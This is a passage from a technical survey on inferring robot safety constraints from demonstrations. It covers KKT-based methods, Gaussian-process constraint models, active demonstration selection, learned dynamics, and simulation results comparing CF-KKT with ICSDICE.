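subject to h(sₜ₊₁, θ) ≥ (1 − γ)h(sₜ, θ).

Here u_nom is the planner's proposed control, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The constraint is a control barrier function condition, which lets h fall by at most a fraction γ of its current value in each step. The robot must therefore slow down gradually as it approaches the obstacle, and the filter starts to act well before contact.

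The demonstrator now solves a small problem at every step instead of one large problem for the whole trajectory. If the filter intervenes, the stationarity condition for that step is

u_safe − u_nom = λ∇ᵤh(sₜ₊₁, θ), with λ > 0.

For a round obstacle and a robot that can accelerate equally well in every direction, the correction points directly away from the obstacle's centre, so the learner can infer which line the centre lies on. The constraint is also tight, which gives the distance to the centre.

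Suppose a robot at (0, 0) chooses its displacement directly, γ is 0.5 and the obstacle has radius 1. The planner wants to move by (3, 0), but the robot moves by only (2, 0). The correction is (−1, 0), so the obstacle must be straight ahead, with its centre at (2 + d, 0) for some positive d. The tight constraint reads

d² − 1 = 0.5((d + 2)² − 1),

or d² − 4d − 5 = 0. Its only positive solution is d = 5, so the centre is at (7, 0). One corrected step is enough to locate the obstacle, and the robot is still 4 units from its edge. With the methods for whole trajectories, a demonstration has to touch an obstacle before the learner can locate its boundary.

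Nguyen and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for round and elliptical obstacles of known shape and size, provided the filter is active and the robot can move in as many independent directions as there are unknown coordinates. A cart on a rail, for instance, can only be pushed forwards or backwards, so its corrections can't fully locate an obstacle in the plane. For other constraints, they give a more general condition that is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. A flat wall with an unknown offset fails this condition because the correction has the same direction for every offset, but the tight constraint still determines the offset.

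The learner has to know the filter in detail, including the value of γ. If it wrongly assumed γ = 0.25 in the example, the equation would become d² − 12d − 13 = 0, and the learner would place the obstacle's centre at (15, 0) instead of (7, 0). It also has to know u_nom, the control that the other robot would have chosen without the obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues can assume this because their robots work as a team with a common goal and run the same planner.

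### Learning from a teammate's corrections

Nguyen and colleagues have in mind a team of robots that carry furniture together and can't communicate. One robot may know about an obstacle that another doesn't. The robots also have to stay a distance d apart, within a tolerance ε, so a correction can come from the obstacle, this formation rule or both.

When both constraints are active, the stationarity condition has two multipliers. In the plane, the learner then has three equations for four unknowns: the two coordinates of the obstacle and the two multipliers. A curve of obstacle positions can therefore explain the correction equally well. The learner uses Newton's method to find a solution close to the one it would get by ignoring the formation rule. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the iterations converge if the term that keeps the solution close to this starting point has enough weight.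 But convergence doesn't ensure that the inferred position is the true one, because there is still one equation too few.

The robots take turns so that their corrections are easy to interpret. At each step one robot, the demonstrator, acts on everything it knows, while the others avoid only the obstacles that the whole team knows about. The other robots compare the demonstrator's control with the planned one and add any obstacle they infer to their own lists. They ignore very small corrections and any that the formation rule alone can explain.

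The demonstrator keeps a distance of r + d + ε from the obstacle's centre. Since every teammate stays within d + ε of the demonstrator, each remains at least r from the centre, even before inferring anything. This is the core of the team's safety guarantee, which also requires every robot to start far enough from all obstacles. However, the demonstrator has to take a wide detour. With an obstacle radius r of 0.5 metres, a spacing d of 1 metre and a tolerance ε of 0.1 metres, it has to stay 1.6 metres from the centre.

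Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a team of two among two or three random obstacles. They compared two filters, one with the gradual condition and one that only forbids entering the circle. They also compared two ways of inferring the obstacle. One of these, input matching, tries different positions, runs the filter for each and keeps the position that best reproduces the observed control. They limited it to 100 iterations so that it could run in real time.

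| Filter | Inference | Collisions per trip | False obstacles per trip | Position error | Obstacles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | KKT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Gradual | Input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Circle only | KKT | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Circle only | Input matching | 6.7 | 0.0 | – | 0% |

The choice of filter affected collisions and the number of obstacles found more than the choice of inference method did. With the circle-only filter, the demonstrator often reacted only after its teammate had hit the obstacle. KKT inference made the estimated obstacle positions far more accurate and eliminated false obstacles. Even the best combination had a few collisions, so the conditions of the safety guarantee can't have held on every trip.

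Teams of three and four also reached their goals in simulation. When two teams crossed paths, each treated the other as a moving obstacle and enlarged the safety radius by the maximum distance the other could travel in one time step.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues tied two four-legged robots together with a rope. Only the rear robot had the obstacles' locations, and the front one inferred them from the rear one's corrections in time to avoid a round object and, in a second test, to pass through a gap between two walls. Motion-capture cameras tracked both robots, and each could read the other's filtered control directly. The corrections would be much noisier if a robot had to estimate its partner's control from onboard cameras.

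## Constraints whose formula is unknown, and choosing new demonstrations

All the methods so far are given the formula for g and only have to find its parameters. But a user may not know whether a forbidden region is one box or five, or whether boxes describe it at all. The learner can then infer how many boxes it needs, or it can drop the formula and fit a flexible function to the points where an unknown constraint limits the demonstrations.

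### Adding boxes one at a time

Chou and colleagues begin with a single box and look for a θ that satisfies the KKT conditions of every demonstration. If the solver proves that none exists, they add another box and try again until the problem has a solution. In the quadrotor experiment, the learner started with one box for each constraint and found the second building this way.

The procedure finds only a lower bound on the number of boxes. If it fails with one box, the constraint needs at least two, but if it succeeds with two, there may still be a third building that no demonstration came near. Chou and colleagues introduced the procedure in their 2019 work on sampling, where they point out that data alone can never provide an upper bound.

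If the number is too low, the learner can certify false claims. Suppose that, seen from above, two square buildings have an alley between them. One covers x = 0 to 1 and the other x = 2 to 3, both from y = 0 to 1. As before, each path has one free waypoint and minimizes the sum of squared step lengths.

| Start | Goal | Waypoint | Presses against |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 0.5) | left side of the left building |
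| (2.5, −1) | (2.5, 2) | (3, 0.5) | right side of the right building |
| (−2.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | top side of the left building |
| (−2.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | bottom side of the left building |

The box from x = 0 to 3 and y = 0 to 1 is the only single box that satisfies the KKT conditions of all four paths. The learner stops at one box and certifies the free alley as unsafe, so the robot has to take a detour. It also certifies everything outside the box as safe, including the site of any third building, so the robot could crash into it.

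A fifth path straight through the alley would expose the first error, because no single box is consistent with all five paths. The learner would add a second box, but the learner would still certify the site of the third building as safe, because both boxes have to stay where the demonstrations touch them.

Chou and colleagues saw the milder error in their test with the U-shaped obstacle, a union of three boxes. Two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, and the learner wrongly certified some free space as unsafe. The third demonstration required a third box, and the learner then no longer certified any free space as unsafe.

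If the user knows an upper limit on the number of boxes, giving the learner that many from the start restores the guarantee. The true constraint is then among the candidates, since a spare box can have zero size or lie inside another. But a spare box can also lie anywhere that no demonstration has been. Unless boxes have a minimum size, the learner can then certify only the demonstrated states as safe, which is of little use to a planner.

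Chou and colleagues tested a forbidden region shaped like a diagonal letter I, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The learner needed three boxes after one demonstration, five after two, and six after three or four. The boxes approximated the region well, but the proof that certificates are correct doesn't apply to shapes like this, because the true constraint is never among the candidates.

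Imperfect demonstrations also make it hard to tell when another box is needed, because the relaxed problem, which minimizes the KKT residuals, always has a solution. The user has to decide how large a drop in the residual justifies adding one.

Each box also adds binary variables at every recorded state. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Wang, Chou and Berenson) describes an attempt to learn a tree-like obstacle this way from 13 simulated quadrotor flights. With fewer than ten boxes the fit was poor, and with more than ten the solver found only poor solutions within an hour. The ten-box model missed the upper part of the tree and wrongly marked 16.8% of the test points as safe.

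### Reading the boundary without a formula

A bend in a path reveals a point on the constraint boundary and the direction the boundary faces there, whatever formula describes the rest of the boundary. Chou and colleagues extract these points and directions from the demonstrations and fit a function to them.

To find the points where a path touches the constraint boundary, the method runs the tightness test from the constructed example, which solves one linear program per time step. The test misses contact where a path runs along a straight stretch of boundary, because the path can satisfy the KKT conditions there without the constraint.

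To find the direction, they set the multiplier to 1 at every step known to be tight and to zero everywhere else, and solve for the gradient w of the unknown constraint. For the detour through (1, 1), stationarity becomes

(0, 4) + 1 · w = (0, 0),

so w = (0, −4). The true gradient in that example was (0, −1) with a multiplier of 4. The learner recovers the right direction but not the right length, and only the direction matters for the shape of the obstacle. Fixing the multiplier also removes the product of two unknowns, so this problem is a linear program too.

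Other active constraints can make the direction ambiguous. Suppose a known rule keeps the waypoint at x ≥ 1. At (1, 1) this rule is tight, and it can push the waypoint to the right with any strength λ ≥ 0. Stationarity is then

(0, 4) + λ(−1, 0) + w = (0, 0),

which gives w = (λ, −4). The vertical part still proves that the unknown constraint is tight, but its surface could be level or tilted. Chou and colleagues therefore check each direction before using it. They search for another gradient that isn't parallel to the one they found, and for one that points the opposite way. If neither exists, they prove that the true gradient is a positive multiple of the recovered one. They discard contact points that don't pass.

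### Fitting a Gaussian process

The learner now has a list of points where g is zero, with a gradient at each. It estimates g everywhere else with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Given data, the process gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every other point, and the standard deviation usually grows with distance from the data.

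The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the gradients can be used as data alongside the zeros. Recorded states that are not on the boundary provide only the inequality g ≤ 0, which can't be used as data in the same way. Chou and colleagues instead use these states when tuning the settings of the Gaussian process, by penalizing settings under which it doesn't predict that the recorded states are safe by a chosen margin.

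The detour shows what such a model predicts. Consider only the heights directly above and below the waypoint (1, 1). The data are g = 0 at height 1 and a slope of −4 there. Suppose the prior has mean zero, and that the values of g at two heights a distance d apart have a covariance of 16 exp(−d²/2), which is a common form. At a distance d above the waypoint, the model then gives

mean = −4d exp(−d²/2)

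standard deviation = 4 √(1 − (1 + d²) exp(−d²)).

The probability that a state is safe is the probability that g is at most zero:

| Height | Distance above the waypoint | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 51% |

Below the waypoint, the same figures give the probability that a state is unsafe. Near the contact point, the model's probability of the correct label is close to 1, but three units away it is only slightly above one half. A learner given that the obstacle was a flat-topped block would have certified every height above 1 as safe from the same detour, because the formula allows that extrapolation. A Gaussian process has nothing comparable.

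### Planning with a chosen probability of safety

The user picks a target probability, such as 90%, that a whole trajectory is safe. This is stricter than requiring 90% at each state, because a trajectory fails if any of its states is unsafe.

Wang and colleagues divided the permitted risk among the time steps. With a total risk of 10% and 30 states, each state may have a risk of about 0.33%. This is valid but too cautious, because it ignores that neighbouring states tend to be safe or unsafe together.

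The later version by Chou and colleagues calculates the probability for the whole trajectory. The values of g at its K states follow a K-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and standard software can compute the probability that all of them are at most zero. Their planner grows a tree of possible motions from the start. Before adding a state, it calculates this probability for the entire path from the start to that state and rejects the state if the probability is below the chosen level.

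With a known formula and exact demonstrations, every state in the guaranteed-safe set is safe. The Gaussian process gives only a probability of safety, which is 90% for a plan if the possible constraints that the plan satisfies have a total probability of 90% under the model. If real obstacles are less smooth than the model assumes, or lie where no demonstration has been, the true probability could be quite different.

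### Results for the car, the quadrotor and the arm

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with demonstrations from a trajectory optimizer:

- A car drove over hilly ground and had to stay below a maximum elevation. The learner had nine demonstrations and no map of the hills.
- A quadrotor avoided two box-shaped obstacles in 24 short flights.
- The quadrotor avoided a tree made of three ellipsoids in 25 flights.
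- A planar arm with three joints avoided an obstacle in 50 motions. The learner had to find the forbidden combinations of joint angles, which form a complicated shape even when the obstacle is simple.

They compared the Gaussian process with the method that uses boxes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, then the percentage wrongly marked unsafe. The middle column counts a state as safe only if the estimate of g is at least two standard deviations below zero.

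| Task | Gaussian process | With a margin of two standard deviations | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.74 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.95 / 0.12 |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 3.23 / 1.65 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.16 |
| Planar arm | 1.40 / 0.66 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.81 |

When the obstacles were two boxes and the learner was given that information, the box method recovered them perfectly. The Gaussian process is biased toward smooth functions and produced ripples around the edges. On the other three tasks, the box method marked many more unsafe states as safe than the Gaussian process did, even though it had 20 boxes and an hour for the car, six boxes and two hours for the tree, and ten boxes and six hours for the arm. A neural network trained on the same contact points also did much worse than the Gaussian process, probably because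 there were only about a hundred points.

The margin almost eliminates the dangerous errors, but it also rules out most of the car's map, because the model's uncertainty is high everywhere far from the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues argue that this can be desirable, since it keeps the robot near places where people have shown it what is safe. They also list it as a limitation, because it may restrict the robot needlessly. Without a margin, most of the errors were inside obstacles or along stretches of boundary with few contact points.

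The car experiment also shows that the tightness test can separate known limits from unknown ones. One path curved only because of how the car steers, and the test correctly found no contact with the boundary along it. The direction was ambiguous mainly just before the car reached the boundary and just after it left, when the car may be braking or turning to stay safe.

With the required probability set to 90%, planning took about three minutes for the car, 90 seconds for the quadrotor near the tree and two minutes for the arm. The five plans shown for the car and the six for the quadrotor all satisfied the true constraint. But 11 plans are too few to check whether the real probability is 90%, because even if it were only 80%, all 11 would be safe about 9% of the time.

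The method also assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. In a noisy recording, the known constraints almost never balance the cost exactly, so the test as stated would indicate contact at nearly every step. Wang and colleagues suggest ignoring residuals below a threshold, which leaves the problem of choosing that threshold.

### Rules about the order of events

Sometimes the unknown part of a constraint is its logic. For example, a robot may have to pick up a cup before going to the counter, and stay away from the stove throughout. Linear temporal logic can express such rules by combining basic statements, such as "the hand is in this region", with words like "before", "eventually" and "always". *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions to find the numbers in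 the basic statements, such as the edges of the region. A separate search finds the logical structure, using counterexamples to reject candidates. The paper proves that the estimated regions are conservative and that the search is complete, meaning that it will find a formula consistent with the demonstrations. It also tests the method on a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor.

### Asking for the most useful demonstration

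All these methods depend on where the demonstrations happen to touch the constraint. When Chou and colleagues repeated the U-shaped obstacle test with random demonstrations, the learner certified more free space as safe but less of the obstacle as unsafe, because many of the paths never came near it. A learner that can request demonstrations could avoid this waste.

The active learning method of Qiu and colleagues builds on the Gaussian process. It repeats the following steps for a few rounds:

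1. Fit a Gaussian process to the contact points found so far.
2. Draw several functions from it at random. Each is a possible constraint that agrees with the data.
3. On the boundary of each possible constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process has the largest variance.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the cheapest path should press against that point.
5. Obtain the demonstrations and add them to the data.

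The method searches for uncertain points on a boundary because a demonstration can touch a constraint only at its boundary. A point in the middle of a large unexplored area may be just as uncertain, but a path through open space there would show only that the path itself is safe.

The fourth step is the hardest, since the learner doesn't know the true constraint and can't calculate the optimal path. Qiu and colleagues use geometry instead. Suppose one possible obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the boundary point the learner is least sure of is the top, (0, 1). The learner picks a point just inside the disc, such as (0, 0.9), and draws a line through it parallel to the surface at (0, 1). The line y = 0.9 leaves the disc at about x = −0.44 and x = 0.44, so the learner might ask for a path from (−0.45, 0.9) to (0.45, 0.9). The straight route passes just under the top of the disc,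 so if the guess is right, the demonstrator has to go over the top, and the path touches the boundary at (0, 1).

In three or more dimensions, many lines run parallel to the surface. The learner picks the direction in which the possible obstacle extends furthest, then looks for the nearest safe point on each side.

This works where the obstacle bulges outwards. At the bottom of a hollow, such as the inside of a bowl, a line just below the surface runs through solid material in both directions and may reach free space only a long way off, if at all. The learner therefore also searches along the gradient, at right angles to the surface. This search gives one endpoint in the hollow and another on the far side of the obstacle, so the demonstrator has to go around, and the path is likely to touch the obstacle. Because the true boundary may bulge outwards or cave in, the learner requests both pairs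 of endpoints for every possible constraint it has drawn.

Neither search guarantees that the path will touch the obstacle at the intended point. If the guessed constraint is wrong, the path may touch the obstacle somewhere else or not at all.

### Chosen against random demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with one that picks starts and goals at random. They used each learned constraint to classify many test states as safe or unsafe. The error counts below follow from the accuracies they report.

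| Robot | Obstacle | Test states | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | rounded diamond | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Unicycle | two ellipses | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Unicycle | hourglass | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | hourglass | 27,000 | about 219 | about 1,558 |

Most of the improvement came near the edges of the obstacles, since both methods classified the interiors well. The hourglass has a narrow waist, which random paths may easily miss. Choosing the demonstrations reduced errors by the smallest proportion, from 77 to about 60 out of 2,500, with a rectangular obstacle and a robot whose controls set its acceleration. Even well-placed data can't fully correct the errors that a smooth model makes on a shape with corners.

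For an arm with seven joints, the constraint applies to all seven angles at once. Qiu and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real arm with a physical obstacle. They report fewer errors than with random requests, but they don't give an accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well. Their evidence for the arm is a set of three-dimensional slices, so it is weaker than the evidence for the other robots.

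### When a requested start is unsafe

The most informative endpoints are close to a boundary whose position the learner doesn't know, so some of them may lie inside the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues require each endpoint to be safe under the possible constraint that led to the request, and to have a minimum probability of safety under the Gaussian process. In their experiments this minimum was 55% for most endpoints and 30% for the start in the search along the gradient. If two endpoints each had a 55% chance of being safe, and these chances were independent, both would be safe about 30% of the time. The method also often penalizes violations of these requirements instead of forbidding them, because the solver's initial guess may not satisfy them.

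If a requested start is inside the obstacle, no safe demonstration can begin there. This wastes a request in simulation, but on a real robot, an automated system that tried to move to the start could cause a collision, which learning from safe demonstrations is meant to avoid.

A person can refuse to demonstrate from a requested start, and the learner should then treat the refusal as data. If the constraint's formula is known, the learner can add the condition g(p, θ) > 0 for the refused state p, as it does when a moving robot's sensors find a state blocked. A Gaussian process needs a little more work, because a refusal reveals the sign of g at p but not its value.

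For an unattended robot, choosing starts and goals only from states visited in earlier demonstrations would be safer, but it would rule out some of the most informative requests. In the disc example, if the nearest visited states were at (−2, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), the straight path between them would pass half a unit above the disc and provide no information about its top. The learner would have to find another pair of visited states whose connecting line crosses the disc, or ask a person to approve a start closer to the disc.

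## Unknown dynamics and neural-network constraints

Every KKT method so far requires known equations of motion for the robot, because the stationarity condition contains their gradients. A robot with many joints and feet that hit the ground may have no equations that a learner can differentiate. The learner can instead train a neural network on the recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and control, and then differentiate the network. However, the network's gradients can be wrong even when it predicts the recorded motion almost perfectly.

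Suppose a drone's control u sets the height of its waypoint, y = u. The drone would like to fly at height 2 for the view, but effort is expensive, so its cost is (y − 2)² + u². With no obstacle, the best choice is u = 1, which gives a height of 1. The learner has a model with the right prediction, height 1 for u = 1, but with slope s at that point instead of the true slope of 1. It considers an obstacle of unknown height θ below the waypoint. Stationarity has one equation for y and one for u:

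2(y − 2) − μ + ν = 0 and 2u − νs = 0.

Together they give μ = 2/s − 2. With the true slope, μ is zero, so the learner needs no obstacle to explain the height. With a slope of 0.5, μ is 2, and the learner infers an obstacle up to height 1 even though the space is empty.

A model can have such a slope error even when its prediction error is tiny. If it adds a ripple of 0.01 sin(50u) to the true height, its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 0.5. The recordings do little to rule out such ripples, because a good demonstrator applies nearly the same control whenever it is in the same state. For example, the data may include the result of applying u = 1 in a state but not the result of applying u = 1.1 there.

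In this example, any slope below 1, even 0.99, produces a positive multiplier and a false obstacle. A learner with an approximate model therefore has to ignore small multipliers, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

Errors can also compound over time. If we write the dynamics as xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ) = 0, stationarity with respect to xₜ links each dynamics multiplier to the next one:

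νₜ₋₁ = Aₜᵀνₜ − ∇c − μₜ∇g, where Aₜ is the derivative of f with respect to xₜ.

If every learned Aₜ is 2% too large, the effect of a multiplier 100 steps earlier is about seven times too large. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) derives a similar sum of accumulated derivative errors for a different task, training a humanoid robot's controller through a learned model. Chen's model predicts changes in velocity and computes positions from them, as a physics simulator does, so part of its derivative is correct by construction.

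Constraint learning has an advantage over controller training because the trajectory already exists. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) gets the same advantage in controller training by taking trajectories from an accurate simulator and using a learned model only for their derivatives. A KKT learner takes its trajectories from recordings and also uses the learned model only for derivatives, so prediction errors can't alter the states.

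Some training methods use derivatives directly. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) sets a network's initial weights from a few derivatives supplied by a differentiable simulator. With little data, this works better than training on predicted states alone. However, a learner with an accurate differentiable simulator could put the simulator's derivatives straight into the KKT conditions.

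### One demonstration and one unknown number

In their 2026 paper on learning without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues first test learned dynamics with a constraint whose formula is known except for one number, θ. For each robot, they use one expert trajectory both to train the dynamics network and to find θ with the relaxed mixed-integer program. The swimmer and the quadcopter must avoid a ball with a known centre, and θ is its squared radius. The other two robots must keep their horizontal position at or above θ.

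| Robot | True θ | KKT with learned dynamics | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | – |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | – |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt (four-legged walker) | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, an inverse constrained reinforcement learning method that works from a fixed dataset. ICSDICE estimates which behaviour would earn more reward than the expert's and extracts the constraint from that behaviour. In this comparison, it had the same formula for the constraint and additional suboptimal trajectories.

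The KKT method's errors in the table are all on the cautious side because every recorded state is safe and a tight constraint puts θ at the lowest recorded position or, for the ball, at the smallest recorded squared distance from the centre. The learned dynamics therefore only help to decide whether the constraint is tight, and the recorded states alone determine the value of θ. The estimate of −2.05 for the ant suggests that the ant turned back almost a full unit before its limit, which fits its demonstration's larger KKT residuals.

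ICSDICE's error for the ant is more dangerous because it would let the robot go almost a full unit past the limit. But the four tasks are an easy test of learned dynamics. A tilted edge would be harder because the learner would have to infer the edge's direction from the model's gradients.

### Sensitivity to model error

Zhang and colleagues also analyse how far the solution moves when the dynamics network changes slightly. Let ψ be the network's weights and z(ψ) the solution of the inverse problem, which contains θ and all the multipliers. The optimality conditions of the inverse problem are a system of equations F(z, ψ) = 0, and the implicit function theorem gives, for ψ close to ψ̂,

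‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ ‖(∇_z F)⁻¹ ∇_ψ F‖ · ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + a term of order ‖ψ − ψ̂‖².

The theorem requires a smooth network, an invertible matrix ∇_z F, and strict complementarity, which means that exactly one of μₜ and g(pₜ, θ) is zero at each step. A path that touches an obstacle without pressing against it violates strict complementarity because both quantities are zero at the point of contact.

The matrix condition can't hold as stated. Where the constraint is active with μ > 0, the inverse problem requires both g ≤ 0 and μg = 0, and near the solution these reduce to the same equation, g = 0. The inverse problem's multipliers for these two conditions are then not unique, so ∇_z F is not invertible. We can repair the argument by fixing the set of states where the constraint is active and keeping one equation for each. The bound then holds if the reduced system is invertible.

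The bound is local and doesn't specify how large a model error it tolerates. It also measures error in the network weights, which is a poor guide to error in predictions or gradients, and the true dynamics may not correspond to any choice of weights. Under the repaired version, a small change in the model doesn't move θ at all in the four tasks in the table, as long as the same state touches the constraint. The errors that matter are those large enough to create or remove a contact, and the analysis excludes them.

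Learned dynamics also cost the learner its certificates, because under an approximate model the true θ generally doesn't satisfy the KKT conditions exactly.

### A neural constraint trained on single transitions

Zhang and colleagues have no formula for g, so they represent the constraint with a second neural network, ĝ, which takes the full state and control as input. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), trains ĝ with two losses.

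The first loss is based on the KKT conditions. It applies to one recorded transition at a time and adds up four penalties:

- the squared stationarity residual of that transition
- the square of ĝ wherever ĝ is positive, since the expert was safe
- the square of μĝ, for complementary slackness
- the absolute value of ĝ, which discourages the network from placing every expert state deep inside the safe set

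The constraint multiplier is now computed as μ = 100σ(ĝ), and the dynamics multipliers are trainable numbers between −100 and 100. Previously, a solver found both exactly as free unknowns. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1, so μ is about 0.7 at ĝ = −5 and always 50 on the boundary, where ĝ = 0. Only the product μ∇ĝ enters stationarity, so the network can compensate by adjusting the length of its gradient.

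Treating transitions separately simplifies the calculation but changes the stationarity condition. In a real trajectory, xₜ is the result of one step and the start of the next, so its stationarity equation contains both νₜ₋₁ and νₜ. The loss omits νₜ₋₁, as if the demonstrator could have changed xₜ without changing how the robot reached it, so an optimal demonstration need not satisfy the altered condition. Zhang and colleagues also tried the residual for the full trajectory. During training, the loss became infinite or undefined on two of five robots, and the reward collapsed on the other three. They attribute these failures to the recursion that links the multipliers over time.

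### Simulated variations that beat the expert

The second loss provides examples of unsafe behaviour, which the recordings lack. It uses the idea behind the sampled cheaper trajectories, but runs the variations in the learned model:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the controls.
2. Simulate both the altered and the original controls from the same starting state.
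3. Add up the reward of each simulation, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its last state.
4. If the altered version scores higher, presume that it is unsafe and train ĝ to have a positive average along it.

The estimate in the third step matters because a short simulation can look good but end in a bad state. Zhang and colleagues train the estimate on the expert's later rewards.

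A lemma extends the argument about higher-scoring trajectories to these short stretches. If the expert was globally optimal, and the dynamics and the estimate of the best safe continuation are exact, then an altered version that scores higher must violate the constraint somewhere within the 24 steps.

CF-KKT thus starts from locally optimal demonstrations but relies on global optimality for its unsafe examples. Local optimality would cover only small variations of a demonstration, and the method uses large ones. For the simulated robots, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 while controls range from −1 to 1, so a control near zero ends up at one of its limits about 62% of the time. If the expert misses a better safe route, the method can label that route unsafe, as with the path under the plank.

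Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraints of five robots and found that between 92% and 100% contained at least one violation. This is less impressive for the walking robot Walker_ls, because about 74% of the states in the benchmark's suboptimal data violate its constraint, so almost any 24 of them would include a violation. The average in the fourth step also treats the whole path as unsafe, while the lemma guarantees only one unsafe state. In HalfCheetah, none of the selected variations was unsafe after the first step of the path and 83% were unsafe at the last, yet training raises ĝ along the whole path.

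The network makes opposite mistakes when trained on each loss alone. Trained only on the variations, it ranks states well, scoring a randomly chosen unsafe state higher than a randomly chosen safe one 78% of the time on average, but it marks every state in the test data as unsafe. Trained only on the KKT loss, it usually marks too many states as safe, and it ranks states little better than chance on four of the five robots. Trained on both losses, it scores the unsafe state higher 75% of the time on average, and the share of states it marks as safe differs from the true share by an average of 12 percentage points.

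Removing only the stationarity residual from the full method gives a ranking figure of 64% and an error of 47 points in the share of admitted states. The residual therefore helps considerably even in its altered form, although much of the gain in ranking comes from HalfCheetah.

### Comparison with ICSDICE

In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT learned from about 30,000 safe expert transitions per maze. ICSDICE received these and another 7,000 that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425.

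To calculate this score, they mark the 15% of grid positions with the highest values of ĝ as unsafe for every method. This makes methods with different scales comparable, but it tests only how well a method ranks positions, not where it places the boundary. It also limits the score, since even a perfect ranking reaches only 0.75 if 20% of a maze is actually unsafe.

Planning gives a more practical comparison. The table lists the share of time steps the robot spent inside an obstacle. Even with the true map, the robot sometimes clipped a corner.

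| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The robot reached the goal from most starts with both methods, so the improvement did not come from its staying still. In Wide, it succeeded from an average of 17.7 of 20 starts with CF-KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 and 17.3.

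The hardest tests use five walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 50,000 expert transitions for each robot. ICSDICE again had extra data, here 200,000 suboptimal transitions. The next table shows constraint violations per 1,000-step episode, averaged over ten runs. For the last two columns, CF-KKT also had to learn the reward.

| Robot | Violation | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, known reward | Learned reward | Learned reward, gradients matched |
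|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| BlockedAnt | summed speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker_ls | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the known reward, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every robot. On HalfCheetah, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The results are still far from safe, since Walker_ls broke its speed limit in 7% of steps.

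CF-KKT learns the constraint without unsafe data, but the experiment as a whole did use such data. To train the final controllers for every method, Zhang and colleagues took the suboptimal data and removed the transitions that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. A user who had only safe recordings could learn the constraint with CF-KKT but would need another way to train a controller.

The results with learned rewards again show that accurate gradients matter. A network trained only to predict reward values led to more violations than the known reward on every robot, and it did worse than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and HalfCheetah. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well reduced violations on all five robots. This helps explain the violations but isn't a practical fix, because the training needs the true gradients, and a user who had those would have little need to learn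 the reward. Zhang and colleagues did not run a similar test for the dynamics, whose gradients enter the same KKT condition.

### Failures and unavoidable failures

A car travelling at 3 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop, so if it is 1 metre from a wall, it will crash. A careful driver never hits the wall or gets into a state where a crash is unavoidable, so recordings of careful driving contain neither. Should a learned constraint forbid only the wall, or also the states from which the car can no longer avoid it?

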